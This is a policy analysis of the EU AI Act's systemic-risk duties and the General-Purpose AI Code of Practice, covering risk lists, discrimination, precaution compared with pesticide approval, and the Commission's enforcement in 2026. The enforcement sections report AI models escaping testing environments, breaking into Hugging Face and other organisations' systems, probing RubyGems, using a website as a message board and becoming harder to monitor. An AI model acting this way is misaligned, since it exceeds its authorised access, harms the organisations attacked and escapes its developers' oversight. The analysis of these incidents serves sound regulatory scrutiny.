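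The defenders are therefore right about Meta, which has fewer of its questions answered than a signatory does, but their reply does not remove the uncertainty that signatories share. Alder and Birch could not tell from the Code or the guidelines which of them was right. They could learn from how the AI Office treats other companies, but signatories send it their full reports in confidence and publish at most a summary. Unless the AI Office publishes its reasoning, Birch may never find out that it accepted Alder's 45% limit.

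## Does the Code put catastrophes ahead of harms already happening?

Some civil-society groups agree with industry that the Code dwells on unproven dangers. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2024) told the drafters that their first list of risks neglected "evidenced current risks to fundamental rights in favor of theoretical safety risks". Companies could use the same criticism to argue for fewer duties, but CDT wanted stronger protection for fundamental rights, which in EU law include privacy, free expression and freedom from discrimination. It also agreed that the Code should weigh the severity of a harm as well as its likelihood, so it was not asking providers to ignore rare disasters.

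### How the list of risks changed

The first draft appeared on 14 November 2024, according to CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*. That draft named six risks that every signatory would have to treat as systemic. The final version of July 2025 named four and no longer included discrimination.

| Risk | First draft | Second draft | Third draft | Final Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
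| Weapons, cyber offence, manipulation, loss of control | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory |
| AI that speeds up AI research | Compulsory | Part of loss of control | Part of loss of control | Part of loss of control |
| Large-scale discrimination | Compulsory | Compulsory | For "potential consideration" | Companies must consider it |
| Sexual abuse imagery | Open question | Companies must consider it | For "potential consideration" | Companies must consider it |

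The last row covers AI-generated images of child sexual abuse and intimate images of adults made or shared without their consent.

The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) still included discrimination on its compulsory list of risks, with the example of models that help to make high-stakes decisions about large numbers of people. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), published that March, moved it from the compulsory list to a list of other risks, along with threats to privacy and democratic processes. The drafters said they considered the risks left off the compulsory list serious, but thought other laws dealt with them better, such as the Act's own rules for AI systems, EU data protection law and the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms. They also wanted the compulsory list to contain only risks specific to the capabilities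 of the most advanced models.

Neither reason depends on how much evidence there is for a harm. Manipulation stayed on the compulsory list, although the later evidence that chatbots could swing an election is weak, and discrimination came off it after researchers had been measuring biased outputs for years.

### Hugging Face's alternative

The model-sharing platform Hugging Face wanted a different kind of list. In *EU AI Act* (2024), its comments on the first draft, the company called loss of control "a speculative notion" and the weapons risk remote. It thought manipulation depended too much on context to measure in a model alone, and that only cyber offence and discrimination rested on specific models of harm. It suspected the drafters had chosen risks that the largest developers already covered in their safety policies, because those developers would accept them more readily.

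Hugging Face thought the main omission was harm that nobody intends. It argued that companies were putting immature AI into important services at enormous scale, and that a fault could spread through all of them. It said AI-written code could fail the way CrowdStrike's software did in July 2024, when a faulty update from the security company crashed computers around the world. Such a failure would be a disaster on the scale the Act is meant to address, and the clear precedent for it involved neither a malicious user nor a loss of control over AI. The final Code mentions major accidents and critical infrastructure among its examples, but an unintended software failure of this kind doesn't fit well under any of the four compulsory risks.

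Unlike CDT, Hugging Face also wanted to make some of the compulsory duties optional. In *EU AI Act* (2025), its comments on the third draft, it accepted that cyber offence should stay compulsory but suggested moving the other three risks to the optional list, at least until a review in two years. It described loss of control as "closer to a science-fiction scenario" than to a plausible hazard, sixteen months before OpenAI's models got into Hugging Face's systems. It also argued that small developers of open models could not show they had taken proper care over risks on which there was no scientific consensus. Hugging Face has a commercial interest in those developers, who publish their models on its platform.

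### The protests against the third draft

On 25 March 2025, eight of the AI Act's negotiators protested to Henna Virkkunen, the responsible Commission vice-president. They included Brando Benifei, who had led the negotiations for the Parliament, and Carme Artigas, who had led them for the member states' governments during Spain's presidency. They wrote that the draft Code had made it "entirely voluntary" to assess various risks to fundamental rights and democracy, and that this "was never the intention" of their agreement. They worried that a widely used model might adopt extreme political positions, help a foreign state interfere in an election or spread illegal content.

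"Entirely voluntary" was an exaggeration, because the third draft still required signatories to select any other systemic risk they could reasonably foresee if it was specific to their model's high-impact capabilities. But signatories would decide whether a risk met that condition, and the drafters described the extra risks as ones that providers "may choose to assess and mitigate in the future".

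The lawmakers argued that the drafters had confused how the Act classifies models with which risks it requires providers to assess. The Act uses high-impact capabilities to decide which models belong in the systemic-risk class. Once a model is in the class, they said, its provider must assess every risk to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society, whether or not the risk comes from those capabilities. Recital 110 supports them, because its examples of systemic risk include harmful bias and loss of privacy. But Article 3(65), which they negotiated, defines systemic risk itself as "specific to the high-impact capabilities". A court would be unlikely to disregard those words just because the negotiators remembered agreeing to something broader.

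Their argument that a code cannot narrow a law was stronger. The third draft also said that a gap in the Code does not release providers from their duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks. A signatory could therefore follow the Code exactly and still breach Article 55 by ignoring a systemic risk of discrimination. However, the Commission has said it will focus on whether signatories follow the Code, so it is likely to leave that duty unenforced for risks the Code omits.

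A second letter followed, *Civil society's urgent warning*, from groups including the children's rights organisation 5Rights, the Ada Lovelace Institute and CDT's European branch. They focused on children's safety and sexual abuse imagery. They pointed out that if a provider did not select abuse imagery as a risk, outside evaluators might never test for it, and companies building on the model might never receive information about it. They quoted the first edition of the International AI Safety Report, which called abuse imagery, scams, biased outputs and privacy violations "already well established" harms.

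The signatories answered three defences of the draft. The first was that it built on companies' existing safety policies. The signatories replied that only one of the policies the drafters cited made a meaningful attempt to address human rights and child abuse material. This is a good reply, because a list based on what companies already do will leave out whatever they have neglected. The second defence was that these harms arise in finished products and not in models. The signatories answered that developers influence the harms through their choice of training data and later adjustments to the model. The third defence was the wording of Article 3(65). Here the signatories mostly relied on the lawmakers' letter, so their case has the same weakness.

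The signatories wanted the documented harms on the same list as weapons and loss of control. They did not argue for removing the duties on those risks.

### What the final Code requires for discrimination

The protesters got part of what they wanted. In the final text, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, Appendix 1.1 sets out five broad types of risk, with examples that signatories "will draw upon" when they list a model's possible risks. The examples include discrimination, privacy and sexual abuse imagery, so signatories must now consider them. The drafters also added that companies should look for capabilities that could cause "persistent and serious infringement of fundamental rights". But Appendix 1.4, the compulsory list, still contains only the four specified risks.

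The difference matters at almost every step. Suppose the company that makes Larch, the imaginary model used earlier, is assessing both cyber offence and discrimination:

| Step | Cyber offence | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| Put it on the initial list? | Not needed, since it is always assessed | Yes, if Larch could cause it and it could be systemic |
| Treat it as a systemic risk? | Always | Only if the company finds that it meets the definition |
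| Write scenarios, run tests and estimate the harm? | Always | Only if the company has classed it as systemic |
| Set measurable capability tiers? | Always | Only if it is systemic and tiers suit it; otherwise other criteria |

A company must test for cyberattack risks and explain its conclusion even if it doubts the danger, but it can stop at the second step if it doubts the danger of discrimination. The chairs of the safety chapter want that step to be strict, and in a statement published with the final text they urged the Commission to make clear that the duties cover only risks "specific to the frontier of capabilities".

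### Is discrimination specific to the best models?

The answer depends on what "specific" means. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, distinguish three readings:

- Only the most advanced models can cause this kind of harm. This would exclude nearly everything, including cyberattacks, because older models can help with those too.
- The most advanced models make the harm considerably more likely or more severe than older models do.
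- The harm comes from something the most advanced models can do, such as writing text, even if older models can do it equally well.

The three scholars would prefer a broader law but conclude that the second reading fits the current one best. The Commission's guidelines treat high-impact capabilities as those that set the most advanced models apart, which rules out the third reading.

On the second reading, the evidence about discrimination is mixed. Developers can train larger models to avoid openly biased statements, but Hacker and colleagues cite research in which implicit bias grew with size in Meta's Llama and OpenAI's GPT models. They still think large-scale discrimination qualifies, largely because people use the most advanced models more widely and trust them more.

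Suppose an older model unfairly rejects 4% of the women whose job applications it screens, and Larch unfairly rejects 3%. If employers use the older model to screen 100,000 women and Larch to screen a million, the older model unfairly rejects 4,000 women and Larch 30,000, although Larch is less biased. The extra harm arguably comes from Larch's capabilities, because those capabilities are why employers chose it. Larch's maker could answer that the extra harm comes from sales, and that Article 3(65) treats a model's reach separately from its capabilities. The first view is reasonable, but a company that wanted to drop discrimination at the second step would have a respectable argument.

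Some other present harms fit the definition less well. Models still state falsehoods confidently, but more advanced ones do it less often. In one study that Hacker and colleagues cite, the rate was 40% for GPT-3.5 and 29% for GPT-4. They think this could count as systemic only in narrow circumstances, for example if better models make their errors more convincing. Fake intimate images, which have real victims, fit the definition worst because image models far from the frontier already produce them.

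The definition also requires a significant impact on the "Union market", which seems a poor fit for injuries to dignity or privacy. Hacker and colleagues argue that the phrase should include the rights on which the EU's market rests. This broader reading may matter little for discrimination, since unfair hiring and lending distort markets in the ordinary economic sense.

### Do other laws already cover these harms?

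The drafters replied that present harms belong under other laws. The AI Act itself bans certain manipulative techniques and treats recruitment as a high-risk use. But the high-risk rules, which were due in August 2026 when the drafters gave this reason, will now apply to recruitment only from December 2027. Until then, companies don't have to follow the rules the drafters were relying on to address discrimination in hiring.

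Even once they apply, these rules will cover particular systems and uses. A chatbot that gives women worse career advice may fall outside every high-risk category. A company that builds a recruitment tool on Larch can test the tool for bias, but it usually can't inspect or change Larch's training data. If a hundred companies build tools on Larch, each may have to correct the same fault separately.

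Tests of separate products might also miss what happens when they all share a model. Suppose an applicant seeks five jobs, and each employer has a 10% chance of rejecting her unfairly. If the employers judge independently, the chance that all five reject her unfairly is 1 in 100,000. If all five use Larch and it gives her application the same result each time, the chance is 10%. Each employer sees a 10% error rate in both cases, so none of them would notice the difference. Hacker and colleagues call this dependence on one model a "monoculture" and regard it as a source of systemic risk. The provider is much better placed to look for it than any of its customers.

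The drafters' approach has some merit because bias depends heavily on context. A developer can't test a model for every job, country and language it might be used in, so companies that build products on it would still have to run their own tests. But a developer can run some checks on the model itself. It could give Larch thousands of pairs of job applications that differ only in the applicant's name and compare the model's answers. The case for such a test is strong because the harm is well documented and the test would cost far less than an eight-week laboratory trial.

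### What the Digital Services Act adds

The Digital Services Act is the best candidate to fill the gap. Its strictest duties apply to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These services must assess and mitigate four kinds of systemic risk: the spread of illegal content; harm to fundamental rights, including non-discrimination; harm to public debate, elections and public security; and harm related to gender-based violence, public health and children. Hacker and colleagues think this older law identifies systemic risk better than the AI Act does, because it does not require a risk to be specific to the most advanced technology or to affect the EU's market.

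When they wrote, the Commission was considering whether to apply these duties to ChatGPT's search service. It has since designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, so OpenAI must assess discrimination and risks to children in that service even if older models pose them too. This makes the drafters' reply much stronger for the most popular chatbot than it was in March 2025.

But the designation applies to a service, not to the model behind it. If a recruitment company pays for direct access to the same OpenAI model, its tool is not a search engine, so the Digital Services Act does not cover it. The Act also does not cover a chatbot with too few users, or a model that people download and run themselves. When Grok produced sexualised images of people without their consent, the images spread on X, which is large enough to come under the Act's strictest duties, but a small app offering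 the same image generator would not have been subject to them.

xAI, which makes Grok, had by then signed the Code's safety chapter, with non-consensual intimate images among its examples. That did not prevent the scandal. It would be premature to call this a breach of the Code, because xAI's risk assessment is confidential and the image generator may not have belonged to a model in the systemic-risk class. It does suggest that a duty to consider a harm offers little protection if the company can then decide that the harm is not systemic.

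The AI Act and the Digital Services Act can also leave a gap between them. Under Recital 118 of the AI Act, when a very large platform or search engine contains a model, the authorities should presume that the model meets the corresponding AI Act duties, unless significant systemic risks emerge that the Digital Services Act does not cover. Weapons assistance is an obvious example of such a risk, but discrimination is not, because the Digital Services Act covers it explicitly. A provider could therefore argue that assessing its search engine is enough, even if the same model's bias also affects recruitment tools outside that assessment. Hacker and colleagues want companies to assess the model and the platform together, which would help only if the assessment also covered the model's other uses.

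### Would a longer list help?

The simplest change would be to add large-scale discrimination to Appendix 1.4. This could be done without amending the Act, through the regular reviews of the Code that the chairs recommended, for instance every two years. The tests for weapons and cyberattacks could stay, and companies could no longer drop discrimination before testing for it. A company that objected could still decline to sign the Code and argue that discrimination does not meet the legal definition.

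Hacker and colleagues propose a deeper reform, which would require legislation. Any model's harms would count as systemic if they were serious and widespread enough, and separate criteria, such as computation, capability or company size, would determine which providers have to act. This would remove the odd result that a harm stops being systemic when older models can cause it too. It would also make clear that small developers are spared as a policy choice and not because their models are harmless.

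Neither change would do much about apps that turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes. Many of these apps can run on small image models whose developers have no systemic-risk duties and would gain none unless the threshold changed. A ban on such apps, enforced against their sellers, would protect victims better than another entry in the Code.

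## Are the duties too weak to count as precaution?

Each signatory sets its own limits for every risk, so adding discrimination to the compulsory list would not settle how much discrimination a company may accept. Signatories also run most of the tests, report the results, and can release a model without anyone's permission. Some safety researchers and civil-society groups therefore think the duties would do little to prevent a catastrophe, even one that everybody agreed was likely.

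Whether the duties count as precaution depends on which version of the precautionary principle is used. A weak version lets authorities act against a serious risk before they have proof, which is roughly the rule in the Pfizer case. Under a strong version, nobody may begin a dangerous activity until they have shown that it is safe enough. The EU applies something like the strong version to pesticides and medicines, which companies can't sell without prior approval.

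### Companies set their own limits

Larch's maker had chosen the limit that Larch failed to meet in its first assessment. A company whose model is about to fail can add safeguards, delay the release or relax the limit. It must record and explain any change to its Framework and send the AI Office the new version, so it can't relax the limit secretly, but it doesn't need anyone's consent.

Competition gives companies a reason to do this. In its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to confirm that the risks had changed, to announce the adjustment and to remain more protective than the rival. Even with those promises, several companies with similar clauses could gradually weaken their safeguards in response to one another.

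Criteria that companies set for themselves can also lead to caution. OpenAI and Anthropic both added safeguards against biological misuse in 2025, although neither had shown that its model was dangerous. But a duty adds little if it works only when the company is already cautious.

### How a pesticide reaches the market

Under Regulation 1107/2009, the EU's main pesticide law, a company that wants to sell a new insecticide must first get approval for its active substance, the chemical that kills the insects. EU rules list the studies the company must supply, from toxicity in rats to effects on bees. The company pays laboratories to carry them out and sends the results to one member state, which writes an assessment. The European Food Safety Authority reviews that assessment with experts from the other member states and publishes its conclusions. The Commission and the member states then decide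 whether to approve the substance, and a national authority must still authorise each product that contains it.

Compare that with the path Larch took:

| Question | New pesticide | New model under Article 55 and the Code |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the limit on risk? | EU legislators and officials | The company |
| Who chooses the tests? | EU rules list the required studies | The company, which must use state-of-the-art methods |
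| Who runs the tests? | Laboratories that the company pays | The company, usually with outside evaluators |
| Who must check the results before release? | A member state and an EU agency | Nobody |
| Who decides on release? | The Commission and national authorities | The company |
| What if the evidence is inadequate? | The product stays off the market | The model can go on sale unless the company or the Commission stops it |
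| How long does the decision last? | Usually up to 10 years for a new substance | The company updates its report at least every six months |

The AI rules are stronger in the last row, since a pesticide can stay on the market for years before it needs another full review, although the Commission can reopen an approval early.

Pesticide companies also produce their own evidence. In the Blaise case, opponents of the weedkiller glyphosate objected that a company will present its product in the best light. The Court of Justice accepted the arrangement in 2019, but it stressed that the authorities must consider the latest independent research and must not automatically give the applicant's studies the most weight. So a precautionary law can let companies do the testing if someone else judges the results, but Article 55 doesn't require anyone else to judge them before a model is released.

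Since 2021, the EU has also required companies and laboratories to notify the Food Safety Authority of a study before it starts, so a company can't easily hide one whose results it dislikes. Signatories to the Code must describe their tests in the Model Report, but the AI Office has no register of planned tests to check this description against.

The systemic-risk duties include some parts of the strong version of precaution. They apply before any harm has occurred, and they require the company to produce the evidence, leave a safety margin, and not proceed if it finds the risk unacceptable. The duties lack a ban that lasts until the company has satisfied someone else, a public standard for how much risk is too much, and an independent decision before release.

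The duties can still count as precaution under EU law despite those gaps. In its 2000 communication, the Commission treats prior approval as one precautionary tool among several and warns against a general rule that producers must prove safety. The critics' policy argument is stronger. If AI models could cause harm on the scale that the Code describes, it is odd to require prior approval for insecticides but not for models.

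### Would prior approval suit AI models?

The Code's defenders reply that the science is too new for fixed limits. Toxicologists have decades of experience estimating safe doses, but nobody knows what score on a hacking test is safe. Recital (f) of the Code acknowledges that developers are still learning which methods work best, and the Code's chairs wanted regular reviews to keep the text current. A government that approved a model based on an inadequate test might also give the public false confidence.

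Approval is also slow, taking about two and a half to three and a half years for a new active substance. At the rate the AI Security Institute estimated in February 2026, the length of hacking tasks that models can complete would grow about 200-fold in three years, so if assessing a model took that long, officials would finish long after its maker had replaced it.

These are good arguments against copying the pesticide procedure. But immature science only justifies flexible criteria, and doesn't show that the company should be the one to apply them. If experts disagree about how much risk is acceptable, there is less reason to trust the judgement of a company that profits from the release.

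Prior approval also doesn't have to take years. When two large companies want to merge, they must notify the Commission and wait for its approval before completing the deal. The first review normally takes 25 working days, and only difficult cases go further. Under a similar rule for AI, the AI Office would receive each Model Report five weeks before release and could extend the wait if the report raised serious doubts. At present, the report can arrive on the day of release or later.

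A short wait before release would delay useful models, and a rushed review could become a formality. The wait would probably also require an amendment to the Act, which gives the Commission no general power to hold up a release during a review. But this option lies between a three-year licensing process and no check at all, and the argument that the science is immature doesn't rule it out.

### Did the companies write their own rules?

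Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that investigates lobbying, and the German group LobbyControl attribute the Code's flexibility to the access that model developers had to its drafters. *Coded for Privileged Access* (April 2025), which draws on interviews with insiders and on lobbying papers, reports that developers of general-purpose models had dedicated workshops with the experts who led the drafting, while most other participants attended large online meetings, where they could submit written questions and vote for the ones they wanted answered.

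The Act encouraged some of this inequality. Under Article 56, the AI Office may invite providers to help draw up codes, while civil-society groups, academics and others "may support the process". It also makes sense to ask developers how their tests work, since few other people know. But a developer could use a private workshop to explain why a measure was impractical, and a children's charity allowed one question in a crowded meeting had little chance to respond.

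Companies' access gave them an opportunity to weaken the Code, but it doesn't show that they succeeded. The third draft moved discrimination off the compulsory list, as several companies wanted, but the drafters gave legal reasons for the change, and the final text restored part of what critics had lost. The Code also kept requirements that large developers disliked, such as outside evaluation, and Meta refused to sign because it thought the text went too far.

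It's therefore hard to say how much the lobbying changed. Companies' freedom to decide what risk is acceptable, the feature that suits them best, could have come from lobbying, scientific uncertainty or both. Records of the workshops would help separate these explanations by showing which measures the companies opposed and what the drafters changed afterwards.

### The open letter on verification

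In November 2026 three non-profits, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, sent an open letter to the European Council, the body of member states' leaders. Stuart Russell and two members of the European Parliament, Reinier van Lanschot and Lukas Sieper, joined them. According to Uuk's summary, they argue that systemic risk changed dramatically in 2026 because models acquired dangerous hacking abilities and some attacked European computer systems.

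The letter's main criticism of the design is that the most demanding duties rely on what providers declare about themselves. Its signatories want the EU to be able to verify these declarations, including evaluation results. They also want the Commission to follow its requests for information with every step the law allows, from evaluating models to removing them from the market and imposing fines. They don't seem to be asking for a licence before release. They also support Canada's proposal for an international Technology Stability Board for AI, and argue that all these measures would benefit European companies.

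"Self-declaration" fairly describes the usual case. Outside evaluations and the random test samples in the Model Report give officials something to check, but the company picks the evaluators, and five samples from a test with thousands of questions can show only roughly what happened.

A simple calculation shows why checking matters. Suppose Larch's maker could earn an extra 60 million euros by skipping its last month of testing. With a turnover of 20 billion euros, its maximum fine is 600 million. If *p* is the chance that the Commission discovers the breach and imposes the maximum fine, the fine deters a company that cares only about money when:

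*p* × 600 million > 60 million

The company must believe that this chance, *p*, is above 10%. If the AI Office can only read what companies send it, the company may think the chance is much lower. The Office can raise *p* without a change in the law by hiring people who can repeat the tests.

Real companies care about their reputation and the people a model might hurt, so a fine isn't their only reason to comply. The calculation also assumes that a fine after the event is good enough. It may be good enough for a stolen credit-card database, but it isn't for an epidemic, which is why the strong version of precaution requires the check before release.

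### What the Commission can do after release

Officials reply that the Commission has strong powers once a model is on the market. Digital Journal's *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* (2026) reports the EU's position that the Act is powerful enough because it makes companies assess and mitigate risks under threat of large fines or even bans. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, sets out the powers article by article:

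- Article 91 lets the Commission demand documents and information.
- Article 92 lets it evaluate a model, or have experts do so, and demand access for that purpose.
- Article 93 lets it require a company to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.
- Article 101 lets it impose fines.

Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, points out that the powers cover any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is based. A recall could cost a developer more than a fine, because the developer would lose its European customers.

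Article 93 limits how far the Commission can act as a precaution, because it can require a company to mitigate a systemic risk only if an evaluation has given it "serious and substantiated concern". The Commission therefore has to find evidence that the model is dangerous, whereas a pesticide company must persuade the authorities that its product is safe enough. Before requiring measures, the Commission can also hold a structured dialogue with the company and make any commitments it offers binding. This may solve problems quickly when a company cooperates, but it gives a reluctant company more time while the model stays on sale.

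These powers are still much stronger than anything in a voluntary safety policy. How much protection they give depends on whether the AI Office has the staff and political support to use them.

### The first four months of enforcement

Stan put the unit responsible for evaluating models at 36 people just before the powers began on 2 August 2026. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, summarises a New York Times report which found that the AI safety unit had about 40 people by late September and that the Office was still building up the technical knowledge it needed. The European Medicines Agency has around 900 staff, although it oversees far more products.

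Suppose a thorough check of one model takes five people three months, or 15 person-months. Forty people working on nothing else could check 32 models a year. Tens of models are expected to pass the compute threshold, so the unit might barely be able to check each one once, but it would have nobody left to read incident reports, review Frameworks or prepare a case that could withstand a court challenge. It will have to choose which models to examine, and it depends on the companies' own reports to make that choice well.

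The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Each was titled "Simple request for information", but Mätzler found the contents less simple than the title suggested. In an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said the Commission had asked, among other things, how developers stop people or AI systems from stealing their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with the evaluators' advice, and how they monitor use after release. More than 30 companies received separate questions about copyright.

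Virkkunen said the Commission had sent the safety questions to only some providers, because it was already in close contact with others. Cornelißen adds that the requests went mainly to companies without such contact, and that the Commission wouldn't say whether OpenAI or Anthropic had received one. If neither did, the first formal step in enforcing the Act did not include the two companies whose models had just broken into other organisations' systems.

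The Commission's language got tougher in September. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier told AI providers to "get their house in order" and said publicly that the EU could recall a model. The day before, the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The testing gave an EU body some direct knowledge of the models, but it doesn't appear to have been an evaluation under Article 92.

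By 9 October the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic about attacks by AI systems that had got out of control, according to the German report *KI-Angriffe* (2026). Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported five days later that the Commission was investigating the two companies. The companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, which the AI Office considered insufficient, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). Constantin also reports that, according to Virkkunen, the first requests had covered whether companies run their models in environments the models can't break out of.

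In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information. Uuk reports that it asked how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments and safety practices. It also asked about reports that the newest models are technically harder to monitor.

No formal evaluation, order or fine seems to have followed by early December 2026. The Commission had not publicly accused either company of breaking the Act, and the open letter was still urging it to go beyond requests for information.

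Four months is too short to call this a failure. Under the Digital Services Act, the Commission opened proceedings against the platform X in December 2023 and issued its first fine two years later. Careful procedure helps a decision survive in court, as the titanium dioxide case showed. But if the hacking trend estimated in February 2026 continues, the length of the tasks a model can complete would double about five times in two years, a 32-fold increase. An investigation that takes that long could hardly prevent the next breach, even if it punished a past one.

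Mätzler reports that the AI Office has also launched a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a channel for companies that build on the models, and has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing. These steps could partly make up for the lack of staff, since an employee who reports that a company skipped a test can save the AI Office months of work.

### Hugging Face and the testing exemption

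OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is the best test of the design so far. OpenAI reported the incident to the AI Office, but the Commission probably couldn't fine OpenAI for the break-in, even if it found the company careless.

Part of the problem is that the break-in ended almost three weeks before the provision on fines began to apply. EU law doesn't normally allow authorities to apply a new penalty to earlier conduct, so the Commission would probably need to find a failure that continued after 2 August or began later.

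Article 2(8) of the Act also exempts "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before the model goes on the market, so researchers can experiment without following rules written for finished products. The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Act defines that as a deliberate trial of an AI system outside the laboratory, and OpenAI had not planned to test its models on Hugging Face.

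The exemption is hard to reconcile with the systemic-risk duties. Article 55 requires providers to assess risks that may come from "the development" of a model as well as from its sale and use. Under the Code, signatories are to assess risk throughout a model's life, including during training. The European Commission said in a statement to Soares (*Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, 2026) that the duties apply from the start of a model's large pre-training run until its retirement.

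There are at least three ways to read these provisions together:

| Reading | When the duties apply | Result for a model that escapes and is never sold |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow | Only to a model that goes on the market, although its provider must then have dealt with risks from its development | Not covered |
| Effects-based | During testing only if the model escapes and affects the EU market | Covered after it escapes |
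| Full lifecycle | From the start of the large pre-training run | Covered throughout |

Barry Scannell, one of the lawyers who doubted that signing the Code was voluntary, supports the narrow reading. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report in which he says the law "never envisaged the problems we are now seeing". An unnamed Commission official gave Euronews the effects-based reading, saying "We won't enforce in the testing phase" but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. Euronews noted that the incident had affected customers in the EU. The official's position is narrower than the Commission's statement to Soares, unless the Commission means that the duties exist during testing but it won't enforce them.

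The effects-based reading is sensible policy, but the Act's text gives it little support. The test in Article 2(8) is whether a company has placed a model on the market, which means supplying it for distribution or use. OpenAI didn't supply its models to Hugging Face by failing to contain them. Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the difficulty arises because the Act was designed as a product law, and that experts have not agreed on how far the AI Office can use its powers on an unreleased model.

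The Commission has better arguments. According to Stan, one of the two models, GPT-5.6 Sol, was a flagship product. The exemption applies only to activity before a model goes on the market, so it wouldn't cover OpenAI's tests of Sol if Sol was already on sale. Under Recital 97, models with systemic risk should also "always be subject to the relevant obligations", even where a company uses them only internally. But the recital's next sentence excludes models used solely for research and development before release, which fits the unreleased prototype quite well.

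OpenAI and Anthropic signed the Code, and Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, suggested to Soares that regulators examine whether the two companies are keeping their commitments. That would be a good way to find out what went wrong, but a voluntary code can't give the Commission powers it lacks under the Act.

According to Euronews, the Commission compares an escaped model to a virus escaping from a laboratory. The comparison exposes a weakness in the Commission's position, because the EU regulates laboratories before a dangerous microbe gets out. Under its directive on the contained use of genetically modified microorganisms, laboratories must assess the risk and match their containment to it, and they need the authorities' consent before starting more dangerous work. Companies that test medicines on people also need permission for the trial, years before they have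 anything to sell.

Requiring a licence before a finished model is released, as some critics want, would not have prevented the Hugging Face incident, because OpenAI never meant to sell the prototype. Rules for containing models during tests would address such incidents more directly, and they need not apply to a university training a small model. Jahangir (2026) reports in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* that scientific advisers have called for stronger oversight of models that companies develop for internal use.

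### Incidents that went unreported

The AI Office learned about the Hugging Face incident partly because OpenAI told it. The public has learned of other incidents in less reliable ways. On 11 September, independent security researchers reported that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May and had tried to exploit a recently discovered security flaw. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to collect public information, and that it couldn't confirm the attempted attack.

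A Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv that OpenAI had not filed an incident report on RubyGems (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). Soares says the Act required one. That may be too confident, because the Act requires reports only of "serious incidents", and Euractiv notes that the law isn't entirely clear about how serious an incident must be. If the agents only read public files, the incident doesn't seem to meet any part of the definition. If they tried to break in and failed, the incident was a useful warning but may still have fallen below the threshold.

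Accounts differ on whether OpenAI reported a further case, in which its agents used a German-language website as a message board. Cornelißen, citing Reuters, writes that the Commission confirmed on 7 September that OpenAI had filed a report. Euractiv wrote eleven days later that OpenAI had not reported it. The reports are confidential, so outsiders can't check which account is right.

*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face incident but that companies may not have to report future ones. This is a serious gap for a precautionary law. The EU requires airlines and pilots to report many events in which nobody was hurt, because near misses reveal a fault before it causes a crash. But the AI Act's definition of a serious incident mostly covers harm that has already occurred. If a model escaped, found nothing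 worth attacking and stopped, the AI Office would learn a lot about the next model from a report, but the developer could reasonably conclude that it didn't have to file one.

Companies therefore still largely decide what to report after an incident, and when and how, as *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) observes. Euronews reported that the independent experts who advise the AI Office told Virkkunen in October that many incidents may go unreported. Nobody can know how many, but the RubyGems incident stayed hidden for about four months. Other companies besides OpenAI have had incidents too. Anthropic has said that a model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations, and Google said in September that a Gemini model had got into three companies' systems during a cybersecurity test.

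### What Voss and Benifei want

Two members of the European Parliament have criticised the Commission's response for different reasons. Axel Voss, a German conservative from Commission President Ursula von der Leyen's party, said enforcement of the Act was "not on the level" he would like. He thinks the Commission works too slowly for such a fast-moving technology and has neglected the question of who pays when AI causes harm.

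Brando Benifei, who led the Parliament's negotiations on the Act, thinks the AI Office already has the legal powers it needs. He told Soares that the Commission must give the office the political backing, money and expertise "to act immediately". He wants clearer rules and fines large enough to discourage irresponsible companies, but not a ban on research.

Benifei helped write the law, so one would expect him to defend its powers. He is right that the Commission had not used most of them by December. But more staff and political courage wouldn't remove the testing exemption or lower the threshold for reporting an incident, because both are written into the Act. Liability could help with these gaps, because a company that had to compensate its victims would have a reason to contain its models whether or not they were on the market. The Commission withdrew its proposed AI liability directive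 in 2025, and Benifei and other members now want a new one.

Pandit doubts that withdrawing a model would achieve much on its own, because the developer can say it has fixed the fault or moved on to a different model. He suggests that regulators spell out which safeguards they could demand, such as cutting a model off from the internet until its developer has solved the problem. OpenAI voluntarily cut off internet access during its most advanced training runs, and no public order from the Commission prevents it from restoring it.
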